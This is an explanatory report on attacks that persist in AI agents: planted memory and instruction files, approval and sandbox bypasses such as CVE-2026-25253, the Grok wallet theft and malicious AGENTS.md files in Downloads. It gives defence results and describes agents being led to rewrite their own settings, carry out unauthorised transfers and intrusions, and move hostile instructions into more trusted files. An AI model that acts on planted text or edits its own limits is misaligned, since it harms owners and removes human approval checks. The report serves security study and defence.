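Wang, Tu and colleagues tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model that had done worst. Each defence is text that the model reads. The first adds facts to MEMORY.md, such as that refunds are irreversible and that a leaked key can compromise a whole account. The second adds rules to AGENTS.md, mainly that the agent should confirm before acting on outside systems. The third is a security skill called GuardianClaw, a checklist the agent goes through before any action with real consequences.

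| Defence (Sonnet 4.5) | No planting | False fact or habit | Identity files | Malicious skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Facts in MEMORY.md | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Rules in AGENTS.md | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| Checklist, installed only | 16.7% | 71.7% | 76.2% | 83.1% |
| Checklist, loaded every session | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

The checklist did best by a wide margin, probably because it doesn't let a planted entry authorize an action on its own. It asks whether the agent can trace the action to a clear and specific instruction from the owner, and it requires confirmation for anything that rests only on stored notes or assumed habits. It also asks whether the action is reversible, whether it affects many items at once, and whether somebody has described it in reassuring terms.

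The security skill only worked when the researchers loaded it at the start of each session. When it was merely installed, the agent never opened it on its own, even before actions listed in the skill's description, and the success rate of identity attacks fell only from 85.4% to 76.2%.

The checklist probably protects agents less well than the 9.2% figure suggests. A request for confirmation counted as a successful defence, so a checklist that makes the agent ask more often was bound to score well, and the researchers did not report how often it interrupted legitimate work. The checklist also warns about the kind of soft wording that their refund attack used, so an attacker who had read it could choose other words. It barely helped against attacks through skills, where a hidden script does its damage without the model considering the action.

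A fourth measure tried to keep the planted text out in the first place. The researchers added an instruction to AGENTS.md telling the agent to show the owner any change to its files that could affect later sessions, and to wait for approval before writing it. The instruction singled out email addresses and web addresses for special care. Averaged over the four models, it cut the planting rate for memory and identity files from 87.0% to 5.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 accepted nothing, while Sonnet 4.5 still accepted 16.8%. (The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 97%, but these figures amount to 94%.)

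The same instruction stopped most legitimate updates. Wang, Tu and colleagues wrote a matching set of legitimate requests, such as noting a contact's details or a refund policy. The agents recorded all of them without the instruction but only 0.5% to 13.2% with it, depending on the model. The researchers take this as evidence of a basic trade-off between an agent's ability to learn and its safety, since the models could not tell malicious updates from legitimate ones.

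That conclusion seems too strong. Both sets of requests arrived through the owner's chat and had the same structure, so the models had little basis for telling them apart. A person reading the same messages might have done no better. The test also counted only the updates that the agent wrote, although the instruction had told it to propose updates and wait. A legitimate update awaiting approval therefore appears to count as blocked. If the owner answers, the instruction may add roughly one question per update rather than stop the agent from learning.

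However, the percentages don't reflect a weakness in the approval step. The attacker in this test was writing in the owner's chat, and an attacker there could approve the change as well as propose it. The instruction is also stored in a file that the agent can edit, unlike a lock that the operating system enforces.

### When the attacker can only supply a document

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedClaw*, object to the way those tests planted their text. They argue that a user's request to edit a settings file is hard to regard as harmful, so an agent that complies has not clearly failed. In their own tests, the attacker could reach the agent only through material it encountered while working, such as emails, web pages and files. Their objection is a good one when the attacker is a stranger, but it is weaker when the attacker has already become an approved sender, as the flaws in OpenClaw's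 allowlists and pairing allowed.

Planting through outside material still worked in most cases. An OpenClaw agent wrote the attacker's text into USER.md, the owner's profile, in 66.7% of 30 cases with GPT-5.4, 73.3% with Sonnet 4.5, 56.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 83.3% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These rates are lower than those in *Your Agent, Their Asset* for the three models that both teams tested, but the cases differ and the older figures also cover other identity files.

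The way the cases were selected raises the new success rates. A model generated the attacks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that succeeded in a trial run with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which about a fifth of the planting attacks did. The rates therefore measure how well attacks that worked on one model carry over to another, and an attacker's untested first attempt would succeed much less often. But generating attacks until one worked cost less than ten cents per success, so a low success rate per attempt would not hinder an attacker much.

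The agent software made at least as much difference as the model. Li and colleagues ran the same USER.md cases on ZeroClaw, a similar agent built with more attention to security. There, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted none of the planted entries and Sonnet 4.5 accepted 16.7%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted 70.0%. Across all the planting tests, ZeroClaw completed 72.2% of the user's legitimate tasks, fairly close to OpenClaw's 78.5%. SeClaw, another security-focused agent, accepted even fewer planted entries on average but completed only 52.8% of the tasks.

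A single email can plant an entry in an agent's memory and keep the agent from telling the user what it stored. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) reports that this attack succeeded end to end in 87.5% of 56 test cases for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and in 71.4% for Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6.

*Bad Memory* (2026), which covers two agent systems and four models, found that a model may refuse a malicious instruction but leave it in memory, where a later session or a weaker model can pick it up. An owner who switches to a cheaper model for routine work could therefore activate an entry that the previous model had ignored for weeks. After an attack, some agents cleaned their own files or added security rules, but others moved the risky instruction to a more trusted place.

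### A newer model and other kinds of memory

*Your Agent, Their Asset* covers one agent program, 12 scenarios and four models. It tests each kind of planting separately, although an attacker could combine them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.5 with newer versions. The most useful later evidence is in *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Its opening example is similar to the accounts agent. An email misrepresents the user's wishes, the agent stores a preference for forwarding invoices to a certain address, and every later invoice goes there too.

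The researchers strung tasks together into long runs, with a fresh session for each task. They added the attacker's text once, to something the agent read in the first session, and the attacker did nothing after that. They repeated this with five memory systems, which differ in how they store and search notes. The table covers 93 runs in which all the tasks came from one area, such as banking or office work. In the last two columns, a run counts if the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task. For the last column, a second model had refined the attacker's text by trial and error.

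| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later sessions that retrieved it | Runs with a later success | The same, with refined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 14.5% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 38.7% | 66.7% |

Four of the five memory systems stored the attacker's text almost every time. The fifth, Mem0, has a model extract facts from each session, which may have dropped some of the text. The systems differed much more in whether a later search retrieved the attacker's text. In one run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti stored the attacker's words in full, but its search returned only short statements of fact, so the words never reached the model.

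When the plain version of the text reached GPT-5.6 Luna, the model acted on it about a quarter of the time, or less with Mem0. With the refined text and Letta, the rate rose to 64%. The plain-text rates are far below the 80% to 100% use rates for MEMORY.md in the OpenClaw test, but the newer model may not be the reason, because the two studies used different agents, goals and ways of planting.

Letta keeps a small core memory that it always shows the model, much as OpenClaw always shows it the owner's profile. In longer runs that mixed several kinds of task, the attacker's influence in Letta stayed at about 15% of tasks even after more than 30 tasks, while it faded in the other four systems. But when Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with around 50 ordinary conversations, Letta's rate fell to zero, apparently because other content kept the planted text out of the core memory. The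 other four systems remained vulnerable, and the attack still succeeded at least once later in 45% of runs with Memora.

An agent that acts on planted text may also copy the instruction into a new note about what it did. With the refined text, 63% of the A-MEM sessions that retrieved the instruction retrieved at least one of these later copies. If the owner deletes the original entry, the copies remain, and the model may treat several matching notes as an established practice.

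### Harmless background that makes a later request look legitimate

The planted entries described so far contain something an inspector could recognise as wrong, such as a strange address. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies notes with nothing wrong in them. The attacker is the agent's user, who mentions a job, a hobby or a research project in ordinary conversation and later makes a harmful request that fits this background. The agent finds the background in its memory and mistakes the request for a legitimate part of the user's work.

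The researchers tested this with 750 cases and six models. Without memory, the models gave harmful help in 3.1% of cases on average. With memory, the average was between 19% and 23%, depending on the memory system. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never complied without memory, but with OpenClaw's memory they complied in 14.0% and 22.0% of cases, respectively. For the OpenClaw tests, the researchers wrote the notes directly into its memory folder, so these rates don't measure how often the agent would have stored the background by itself. It probably would have stored it, because memory is meant for information such as a person's job.

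In this attack, the user is trying to get past the model's own refusals, and unlike in the backup case, no owner loses data. But the same method could also be used on an agent that several people share. A contractor who is allowed to chat with the accounts agent could mention over a few weeks that they are helping with the supplier migration, then ask for the supplier list. Success would depend on whether the agent keeps separate memories for each person.

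Zhang and colleagues also found that honest notes can loosen safeguards. They gave agents memories of everyday traits such as impatience, then looked at the settings the agents chose when using tools, including logging, the ability to undo a change, and approval steps. With Sonnet 4.6, the share of tasks in which the settings drifted rose from 22.9% without memory to 77.1% with OpenClaw's memory. An attacker could plant such a note, which would name no address and grant no permission, and an owner reading the file might agree with it.

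Their defence, MemGate, is a small neural network that sits between the memory search and the model. A typical search turns the request and each note into vectors, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. It then ranks the notes by cosine similarity, S(q, v) = q·v / (‖q‖ ‖v‖), where q is the request's vector and v is the note's. But a note can be similar to a request without being a good reason to grant it. For each pair, MemGate calculates a mask g, which has a value between 0 and 1 for every number in v. It multiplies each number in v by its mask value and ranks the notes by S(q, v ⊙ g) instead. The researchers trained it on 1,640 artificial examples to favour appropriate notes over misleading ones.

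On OpenClaw with GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, MemGate reduced harmful compliance from 16.8% to 4.4%. It added about a tenth of a second to a typical search, and the agent's score on a test of ordinary memory use rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8. MemGate reduced drift in tool settings much less, from 62.9% to 54.3%.

MemGate would probably not have stopped the backup attack. It filters the notes that a search returns, but OpenClaw loads USER.md in full at the start of a session without searching. Even if the address had been in searchable memory, a note about the backup location is appropriate to retrieve when the owner asks for a backup, and the filter cannot identify who wrote it.

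### The Instagram account takeovers

In 2026 attackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts. Some early reports described something very like a planted contact. In 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, hackers said they had asked the assistant to change the email address on the target's account. Meta has confirmed the takeovers but described a different method. According to its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the assistant sent password-reset links to whatever address the requester supplied, because separate code failed to check it against the address on file. The letter does not mention any change to stored contact details.

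Meta put the number of people potentially affected at 20,225. The true total could be smaller, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*, because the accounts' real owners may have requested some of the resets.

If Meta's account is right, the attackers didn't need to plant a destination beforehand, because they could name one in the request. Meta has promised that before it turns the tool back on, it will add a check that compares the requester's address with the stored one. An attacker would then have to change the stored address first.

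## Turning off approvals and widening permissions

An attacker who has got onto the allowlist can still run into limits on what the agent may do. The accounts agent might hold any payment above £5,000 until somebody confirms it in the company's dashboard. If the attacker raises that limit to £500,000 on Monday, an order to pay £40,000 on Thursday goes through without confirmation, so it needs no cover story or hidden text.

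### The settings that limit an agent's actions

In OpenClaw, a tool policy decides which tools the agent can use, and a sandbox decides where they run. A sandbox is an environment, often a container, that isolates commands from the rest of the owner's machine. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* also describes an elevated mode, which lets permitted senders run commands outside an ordinary sandbox.

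Approval prompts let a person decide whether an agent may run a command. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the agent can ask before every command, ask only about commands missing from an allowlist, or never ask. If a prompt is due and nobody can answer it, the software refuses the command by default. The policy is stored in both the gateway's configuration and a file on the machine that runs the command, and the stricter one applies, so one careless edit doesn't switch the prompts off. Answering a prompt can also change the stored settings, because an owner who chooses to always allow a command adds it to the allowlist.

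Agents that handle money can have limits on amounts and recipients as well.

| Setting | What it normally does | After an attacker changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Holds a command until a person agrees | The command runs and nobody hears about it |
| Sandbox | Keeps the command away from the owner's files | The command runs directly on the owner's machine |
| Tool policy | Removes certain tools from the agent | The agent can use them again |
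| Transfer limit | Rejects large payments or unknown recipients | The payment goes through |

Once an attacker has turned off approvals or widened an agent's permissions, the malicious instruction can come from any sender the agent listens to, so the attacker doesn't have to pose as anyone. It can also come from text hidden in a web page, if the model follows it.

### CVE-2026-25253: one click and three changed settings

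The flaw behind MITRE's one-click case shows how quickly an attacker can remove an agent's limits. *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (depthfirst, 2026) describes how a researcher at the security firm built the attack. RCE, or remote code execution, means running commands on someone else's computer.

The owner of an OpenClaw agent can manage it from a browser dashboard, which stores the gateway's address and the login token it needs to connect. Before the fix, the dashboard also accepted a new gateway address from a link, saved it, and immediately connected to it, sending the token. Opening a link that contained an attacker's address therefore gave the attacker the token.

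Depthfirst considers each of these operations safe in isolation but dangerous in combination. The first seems risky even on its own, because the stored gateway address determines where the dashboard sends the token, and a link could change that address without the owner's agreement.

The stolen token was not enough by itself, because most owners run the gateway on their own machine, where outsiders can't connect to it. The attacker's web page got around this by connecting through the victim's browser, which was already on that machine. Browsers normally stop a page on one site from interacting freely with another site, but they don't apply this rule to WebSockets, which are two-way connections that stay open. The server has to check which site a WebSocket connection comes from, and OpenClaw's gateway didn't. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) confirms that the attack worked even on gateways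 that accepted only local connections.

The token carried both administrator scope and approvals scope. The page used it to turn off the prompts for dangerous commands, then told the gateway to run commands directly on the machine instead of in a container. Both are ordinary changes that an owner can make. The page then ran a command, which in the demonstration only wrote a word to a test file. The victim didn't type or approve anything, and the attack didn't require a flaw in the sandbox.

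OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.1.29 by having the dashboard ask the user to confirm a new gateway address before connecting. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 and lists every earlier version as affected.

A leaked token is still dangerous after an upgrade, so depthfirst also tells owners to replace any token that may have leaked. A victim would also need to restore the original approval and sandbox settings, because the attacker's changes are stored on the victim's machine and neither upgrading nor replacing the token reverses them.

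### CVE-2026-28473: answering the approval request

An attacker who can answer approval prompts may not need to turn them off. Before OpenClaw 2026.2.2, a client with write scope could answer them, although only clients with approvals scope were supposed to.

The gateway refused such a client if it tried to answer a request directly. But write scope allows a client to send chat messages, and one chat command approves or denies pending requests. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28473* (2026) explains that the gateway carried out this command through an internal client with higher privileges, without checking the sender's own scopes. The allowlist flaw CVE-2026-35621 could be exploited through chat in a similar way.

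A script with only write scope could therefore ask the agent to run a command and, if the agent's software asked for approval, approve the command itself. The owner's settings would still have shown approval prompts as switched on. The prompt might have appeared on the owner's screen, but the attacker only had to answer it first.

The flaw did not itself change a stored setting, so it is closer to forging a single approval than to a two-stage attack. In June 2026, OpenClaw's documentation described an option to always allow a command. If the vulnerable versions already offered that option to chat senders, one forged answer could have made this a two-stage attack by leaving a standing permission that outlasted the attacker's token.

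Published severity scores for the flaw differ. GitLab lists 9.8, based on the attacker needing no privileges. The change history in NVD (2026), the US government's database of software flaws, shows that the security firm VulnCheck revised its score on 6 March 2026 to reflect that the attacker needs low privileges. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-23548 · Openclaw · Openclaw* (2026) gives the resulting score, 8.1. The lower score fits the flaw better because the attacker must already hold a token with write scope.

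Positive Technologies adds that the flaw matters most where an operator has chosen to give clients different scopes. It matters little to a solo owner whose devices all have full access. For operators who couldn't upgrade, the company recommended turning off text commands, limiting access to the web chat and dashboard, and not giving write-only tokens to untrusted clients. Following the last recommendation would remove much of the reason to issue write-only tokens.

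The repair worked for about three months. According to the security firm Miggo, a write-scoped client could then use an inherited external route to reach certain commands again, including approval answers. The same fault also reopened the allowlists. Version 2026.5.18 fixed it.

### Protections controlled by the authority they limit

The depthfirst researcher who described the one-click attack notes that OpenClaw's protections "are managed via the API itself", the interface through which programs control the gateway. The token that let the attacker give orders therefore also let them remove the checks on those orders. Approval prompts and sandboxes are useful against a model that someone has misled, because the model doesn't hold an administrator token, but they do little against a person who does.

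Keeping the approval policy in two places and applying the stricter one protects against an owner's mistake in one of them. But an administrator can change both remotely through the gateway, and so can an attacker with the administrator's token.

OpenClaw's trust model openly allows this, and describes approvals as guardrails for the operator's own intentions. The position is consistent, but it leaves the token as the only real barrier, and CVE-2026-25253 let an attacker steal the token with a link. The theft would have done much less harm if the owner's everyday token had lacked administrator authority.

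Under the same trust model, many owners have no approval prompts for an attacker to disable. Depthfirst wrote in February 2026 that OpenClaw asked before running dangerous commands by default. The documentation now says that OpenClaw does not ask by default when it has a single trusted owner, and that this is intentional. On such an installation, an attacker who can get the agent to accept an order does not need to plant a change first.

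#### When the agent can change its own limits

An agent may also be able to change the settings that restrict it, as the flaw in OpenClaw's owner-only configuration tool showed. GitLab's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) covers an earlier gap in that tool's guard, which left several settings unprotected, including the sandbox policy, the gateway's login settings and the list of MCP servers (programs that offer tools to an agent). Version 2026.4.20 extended the guard, but it remained incomplete until the developers replaced it in version 2026.4.23 with the allowlist that OSV describes.

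OpenClaw has since removed every action that writes to the configuration from the tool, according to its *Tool and agent permissions*. To make a lasting change, an agent must request it through another tool, which applies the requesting session's permissions. A person has to approve changes requested in a restricted session, but permitted changes go through without a prompt in a session with full access, including one that has full access by default.

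Whether a settings change needs approval depends on another setting, the session's access level. A client without administrator scope can't switch a session to full access, which blocks the obvious way to avoid approval. But an owner who has kept full access as the default has already given up the approval step, probably without considering that this affects who can edit the configuration.

A sandbox that comes with a user's role is harder to remove. An operator can give colleagues a named role that requires a sandbox, and elevated mode can't bypass it. If the sandbox fails to start, the work stops instead of moving to the owner's machine. OpenClaw records the requirement when a session is created, and changing the person's role later doesn't lift it from that session. An attacker with administrator scope could presumably still edit the role and open a new session, so the design limits the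 damage from lesser tokens more than from an administrator token.

### The theft from Grok's wallet

On 4 May 2026 an attacker took 3 billion DRB, a cryptocurrency token, from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X. The wallet came from Bankr, a service that lets people trade and send cryptocurrency by writing ordinary posts and creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) quotes Bankr's developer, known as 0xDeployer, as saying that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. That rule is sensible for most people, but Grok's account replies to strangers, so a stranger who could get it to post the right sentence could give Bankr orders as the wallet's owner.

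Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, reports that a user had already manipulated Grok into handing over about 4 ETH in trading fees in March 2025, and that Bankr then stopped responding to Grok. According to 0xDeployer, Bankr later rewrote its agent, and the new version did not include the block.

In the 2026 theft, the attacker planted a membership token for Bankr Club, a paid tier of the service, in Grok's wallet. The token was an NFT, a unique item recorded on a blockchain. John reports in *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* that the wallet could make only limited transfers by default and that the token unlocked the full set of tools, including transfers without manual authorisation.

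The attacker then posted a message that reportedly contained Morse code. Grok decoded it and published a reply that tagged Bankr's bot and ordered the transfer. Cryptoast's *Plus de 200 000 dollars volés à une IA* says that Bankr checked whether the wallet held the membership token, then signed and broadcast the transaction. The encoding may have helped the order get past Grok, but Bankr received it in plain English. The attacker deleted the original post and nobody has recovered it, so the only evidence for the Morse code is accounts from people who followed the incident on X.

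The reported losses run from $150,000 to $210,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* also gives $174,000 as the value at the time of the transfer, as does John. CryptoSlate gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) gives about $200,000, and Cryptoast gives about $210,000. The sources report the same number of tokens but value them differently. At $174,000, each DRB was worth about six thousandths of a cent, and Cryptoast reports that the price collapsed right after the transfer.

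About 80% of the money was returned, according to 0xDeployer, which leaves roughly $35,000 unreturned on the $174,000 valuation. CryptoSlate describes reports that the attacker kept some as an informal bug bounty, a reward for finding a flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, rejected that description and called the incident theft. It said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details. The money's return depended on identifying the attacker, which an owner can't count on.

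### A permission that an outsider can give

The sources disagree about how the membership token reached Grok's wallet. John and BeInCrypto write that the attacker sent it as a gift, and the AI Incident Database repeats this as reported. CryptoSlate says the attacker "identified" the token in the wallet before the incident, which suggests it was already there.

The token was more likely a gift. John and BeInCrypto name the address the attacker used, and Grok's own account places the attack after the token's arrival. But John relies partly on a post by an X user, and links to a public transaction record for the DRB transfer, not for the gift. Anyone could settle the matter by checking the wallet's history on the blockchain, which would show when the token arrived and from which address.

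The answer makes little difference to the design of the permission. On a public blockchain, anyone can generally send a token to any address without the recipient's consent. If Bankr's software decided what the wallet could do by checking whether it held a membership token, then anyone who could get such a token could change the wallet's permissions by sending it there. The wallet's contents were in effect a settings file that strangers could edit without breaking into anything.

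Grok's account never needed to move money, so it was safer without the membership that gave it that ability. The arrangement probably seemed harmless because membership is a benefit, like a subscription that a friend pays for. The same risk applies to any permission that software infers from something a person receives, such as an invitation to a shared folder or a place in a group chat.

It is unclear how much the token mattered. CryptoSlate treats it as one part of a broader set of permissions. Bankr now states on a support page that the original Club NFTs are collectibles and do not grant membership, which users buy by subscribing in chat. If Bankr made this change after the theft, it closed the route the attacker had used. If it made the change earlier, the gift may have done nothing, and the missing block on Grok's replies would be enough to explain the loss. The 2025 incident also suggests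 the gift may have been unnecessary, since that attack apparently took only a manipulated reply.

After the theft, Bankr restored a stricter block on Grok's account and pointed users to optional controls, including a switch that stops Bankr from acting on replies on X. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* lists default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. Either limit would have rejected the DRB transfer, and moving $174,000 at $500 a day would have taken almost a year.

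These limits are on a security page of Bankr's website, separate from the chat in which the agent takes orders. An attacker who can only influence what Grok writes could not use that page. Someone who took over the owner's login might be able to, and someone with the wallet's keys could bypass the limits by signing transactions without Bankr. Bankr suffered another breach on 20 May 2026, in which 14 wallets lost about $150,000. According to *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack*, the founder of the security firm SlowMist blamed misplaced trust between automated agents, but Bankr told victims that the attacker might have their seed phrases, the words from which a wallet's keys can be rebuilt. If so, spending limits in Bankr's software would not have protected them.

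### How the two cases differ

| | CVE-2026-25253 | Grok and Bankr |
|---|---|---|
| Setting that changed | Approval prompts, and where commands run | Membership that reportedly unlocked transfers |
| Who could write it | Anyone holding an administrator token | Probably anyone able to send a membership token |
| Who heard about the change | Nobody, as the gateway applied it without a prompt | Apparently nobody |
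| Gap before use | Milliseconds | Not reported |
| Result | A researcher's demonstration | A real theft, about 80% returned |

The OpenClaw attacker had to steal a login token before changing the settings, and the change then looked like the owner's own. In Grok's case, strangers could change the setting without a credential. Replacing the stolen token would have shut out the OpenClaw attacker, but there was no equivalent fix for Grok's wallet because its attacker never held a credential for it.

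A notification would not have been much use in either case. Even if OpenClaw had alerted the owner, the command would have run before anyone could read the alert. Grok's wallet had no administrator at xAI, so an alert about the gift might have reached only Grok's own account. To stop attacks like these, the software has to hold the change until someone approves it, or delay the new permission.

Bankr lets owners add a similar delay by restricting transfers to an allowlist of recipients with a cooldown period. The cooldown presumably means that a newly added recipient has to wait before receiving money, so an attacker who added an address could not use it immediately. Bankr leaves the allowlist off by default.

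## Altering instruction files, tool connections and credentials

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write and run software on a developer's machine and keep many of their settings in the project folder. Colleagues share those files along with the code so that everyone's agent follows the same rules. But anyone who can change the project, or put a file in a folder where the agent starts, can change what the agent does. The attacker doesn't need to be an approved sender, because the agent treats the file as the owner's own.

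### What a coding agent loads when it starts

*Scanning the Harness* (2026), a study of the files around coding agents, distinguishes instruction files from hooks, which run code at set points in a session, and from the declarations that connect an agent to MCP servers. Codex reads its instructions from AGENTS.md, Claude Code from CLAUDE.md and Google's Gemini CLI from GEMINI.md. An agent also needs its model's network address and a login token or key to use the model.

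| What the agent loads | Normal purpose | After one malicious write |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | House rules and coding conventions | The model reads the attacker's rules in every session in that folder |
| Hook | Runs a formatter or a policy check | The attacker's program runs at that point in every session |
| List of MCP servers | Connects databases and other tools | The agent starts the attacker's program as one of its tools |
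| Model address | Points to the model's provider or a company gateway | The agent's requests, and the token sent with them, go to the attacker |
| Login token or key | Identifies the user to a service | The agent may work in an account that the attacker controls |

A change to an agent's configuration file can affect one project or every project, depending on where the file is stored. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Claude Code, Codex and Cursor keep a list of MCP servers in the user's profile that applies to every project, and many agents also read a list from the project folder. The detector built for that study checks only the profile, so it misses servers listed in a project folder. A company relying on a similar inventory would miss a server that an attacker had added to a shared project.

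The agent can also make the change itself. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) found that untrusted text, such as a tool's output, can direct the coding agents Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline to modify their own configuration files. The researchers carried out the attack on Cline, and the altered configuration remained in effect after a restart. OpenClaw's owner-only configuration tool had the same weakness.

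Instruction files work only if the model follows them, but a hook runs without the model having to choose it. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (2026) tested malicious updates to Claude Code's hooks, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, and the attacks succeeded on 92% of 50 targets. Poisoned tool descriptions aimed at the same targets and delivered through hooks succeeded on only 56%, partly because the model still had to decide to call the harmful tool.

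An agent's own user can also exploit an instruction file. According to ETN, a Finnish electronics magazine, Check Point's *AI Security Report 2026* describes a hacker whose requests Claude had refused. The hacker then put penetration-testing instructions in CLAUDE.md, presenting the work as a legitimate security test. Claude adopted them in every later session, and the hacker broke into the systems of nine Mexican government agencies.

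Ordinary working files can also carry an attack from one session to the next. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) tested malicious skills that left content in a saved file for a later session to pick up. The full attack chain worked in all ten file formats, with success rates from 36.5% to 69.8%. The tasks differed between formats, so these rates don't show which format is safest, but they suggest that protecting only the named settings files would leave other files open to attack.

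### Commands that ran before the trust question

When a user first opens a folder in Claude Code, the program asks whether they trust it. In 2025, researchers at the security firm Check Point found three ways a project's settings could do harm with less consent than users would expect from this prompt (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026, *Caught in the Hook*).

The researchers began with a hook that opened the calculator. The trust prompt mentioned running files "with your permission", and Claude Code normally asks before each command. But once they accepted the prompt, the calculator opened immediately, without another request for permission. Anthropic fixed this in August 2025 by making the warning clearer.

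Users now saw a warning that a project's MCP servers might run commands. Donenfeld and Vanunu therefore looked for a way to start a server before the user answered, and found two settings that approve servers automatically. Teams use these settings to save new colleagues some set-up, but a project could use them to approve its own servers. In the test, the calculator opened on top of the unanswered trust question. Anthropic fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-59536, in September 2025 by making servers wait for the user's approval regardless of the project's settings. *git clone && Enjoy Your New Backdoor* (2026) lists 1.0.111 as the fixed version.

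The third flaw, CVE-2026-21852, let a project replace the address of Anthropic's servers with an attacker's. Claude Code began sending requests to that address before the user had answered the trust question, and every request contained the user's API key, the credential that lets a program use the model. A stolen key also gave read and write access to files that colleagues had stored in the same online workspace. Since December 2025, Claude Code has sent nothing until the user confirms. HackerNoon lists versions before 2.0.65 as affected.

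Codex had a related flaw. Daniel Vaughan's *MCP Security in Codex CLI* (2026) explains that a file in a project could redirect Codex to a settings folder inside that project, until OpenAI fixed this in version 0.23.0 in August 2025.

The fixes for CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852 make Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it starts a project's servers or sends any requests. That order is easy to break again because a program does many small things as it starts. On 1 September 2026, Manifold Security disclosed GitSpawn, a class of flaws affecting Claude Code and six other agents. Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) explains that these agents check a project's history with Git, the standard version-control program, before any approval prompt or sandbox applies. Git's settings file can name a program to run. Cloning a project from a server doesn't copy that file, so the danger comes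 from projects that arrive as a zip archive or through a shared folder.

### The instruction file in the Downloads folder

The Check Point researchers built their own malicious projects, but Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, October 2026) describes a planted instruction file found on a customer's computer. The company's software had stopped the customer's coding agent from installing function-color, a package known to be malicious, from npm, the public library of JavaScript code. Weizman and Samet traced the instruction to install it to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, written to look like ordinary engineering notes.

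Nobody knew how the file had got onto the customer's machine. Weizman and Samet point out that a web page can name a file and save it to Downloads without a click. They built a page that did this, so a website is the likely source, though this isn't confirmed. Operating systems block a downloaded program until the user approves it, but they don't do this for plain text files.

In tests reported in Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, Codex changed its own settings and then installed the package in more than 90% of attempts, whatever task the user had given it. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, on an isolated virtual machine. Codex refused a short request to install a package, so the instruction file's length (13 KB) and dull tone probably helped the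 attack.

Codex made the change in the user's personal settings, which it reads in all projects, so the attacker's command runs again each time the user starts Codex. Deleting the planted file would not undo this. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex ignores settings in a project the user hasn't trusted, and even in a trusted project it ignores any that would change the model's address or how Codex logs in. The attack avoids these protections because the user's own settings always load. An attacker who can write to only one folder can therefore gain by persuading the agent to edit a file that has more authority than the planted one.

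Claude Code was much harder to fool, so Weizman and Samet had to write a different file for it. In their CLAUDE.md, they asked the agent to save a small settings change that sent its model requests to a server they controlled, which they presented as a company's internal gateway. Claude Code complied about half the time. The requests carried the user's login token, which the researchers replayed to take over the account without running any code on the victim's machine.

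The attack targets the same address setting as CVE-2026-21852, but the December 2025 fix doesn't prevent it. That fix stops a project from redirecting traffic before the user trusts the project. In this attack, the agent changes the setting after the user has started work. Once the change takes effect, the attacker's server can also pose as the model and tell Claude Code to run commands with the sandbox off. The change normally takes effect the next time Claude Code starts in the folder. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers made it take effect in the same session by getting Claude Code to start a helper agent that immediately connected through their server.

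Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder. Downloads qualifies once the user has worked there, so the user's approval of the folder can also cover a file added later. Claude Code normally asks the user to approve the settings change itself, which gives them a chance to stop it. But the change would look like routine company set-up, and a user in the middle of another task may well agree.

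Forever Security describes exposure in two ways. Its summary for security leaders says that half the companies it measured had employees running these assistants, while elsewhere the post says that about half of its customers run an agent inside the Downloads folder. The second claim is much stronger, and only agents started in that folder are open to this attack. About a quarter of agent sessions opened a browser, so an agent could itself visit the page that plants the file.

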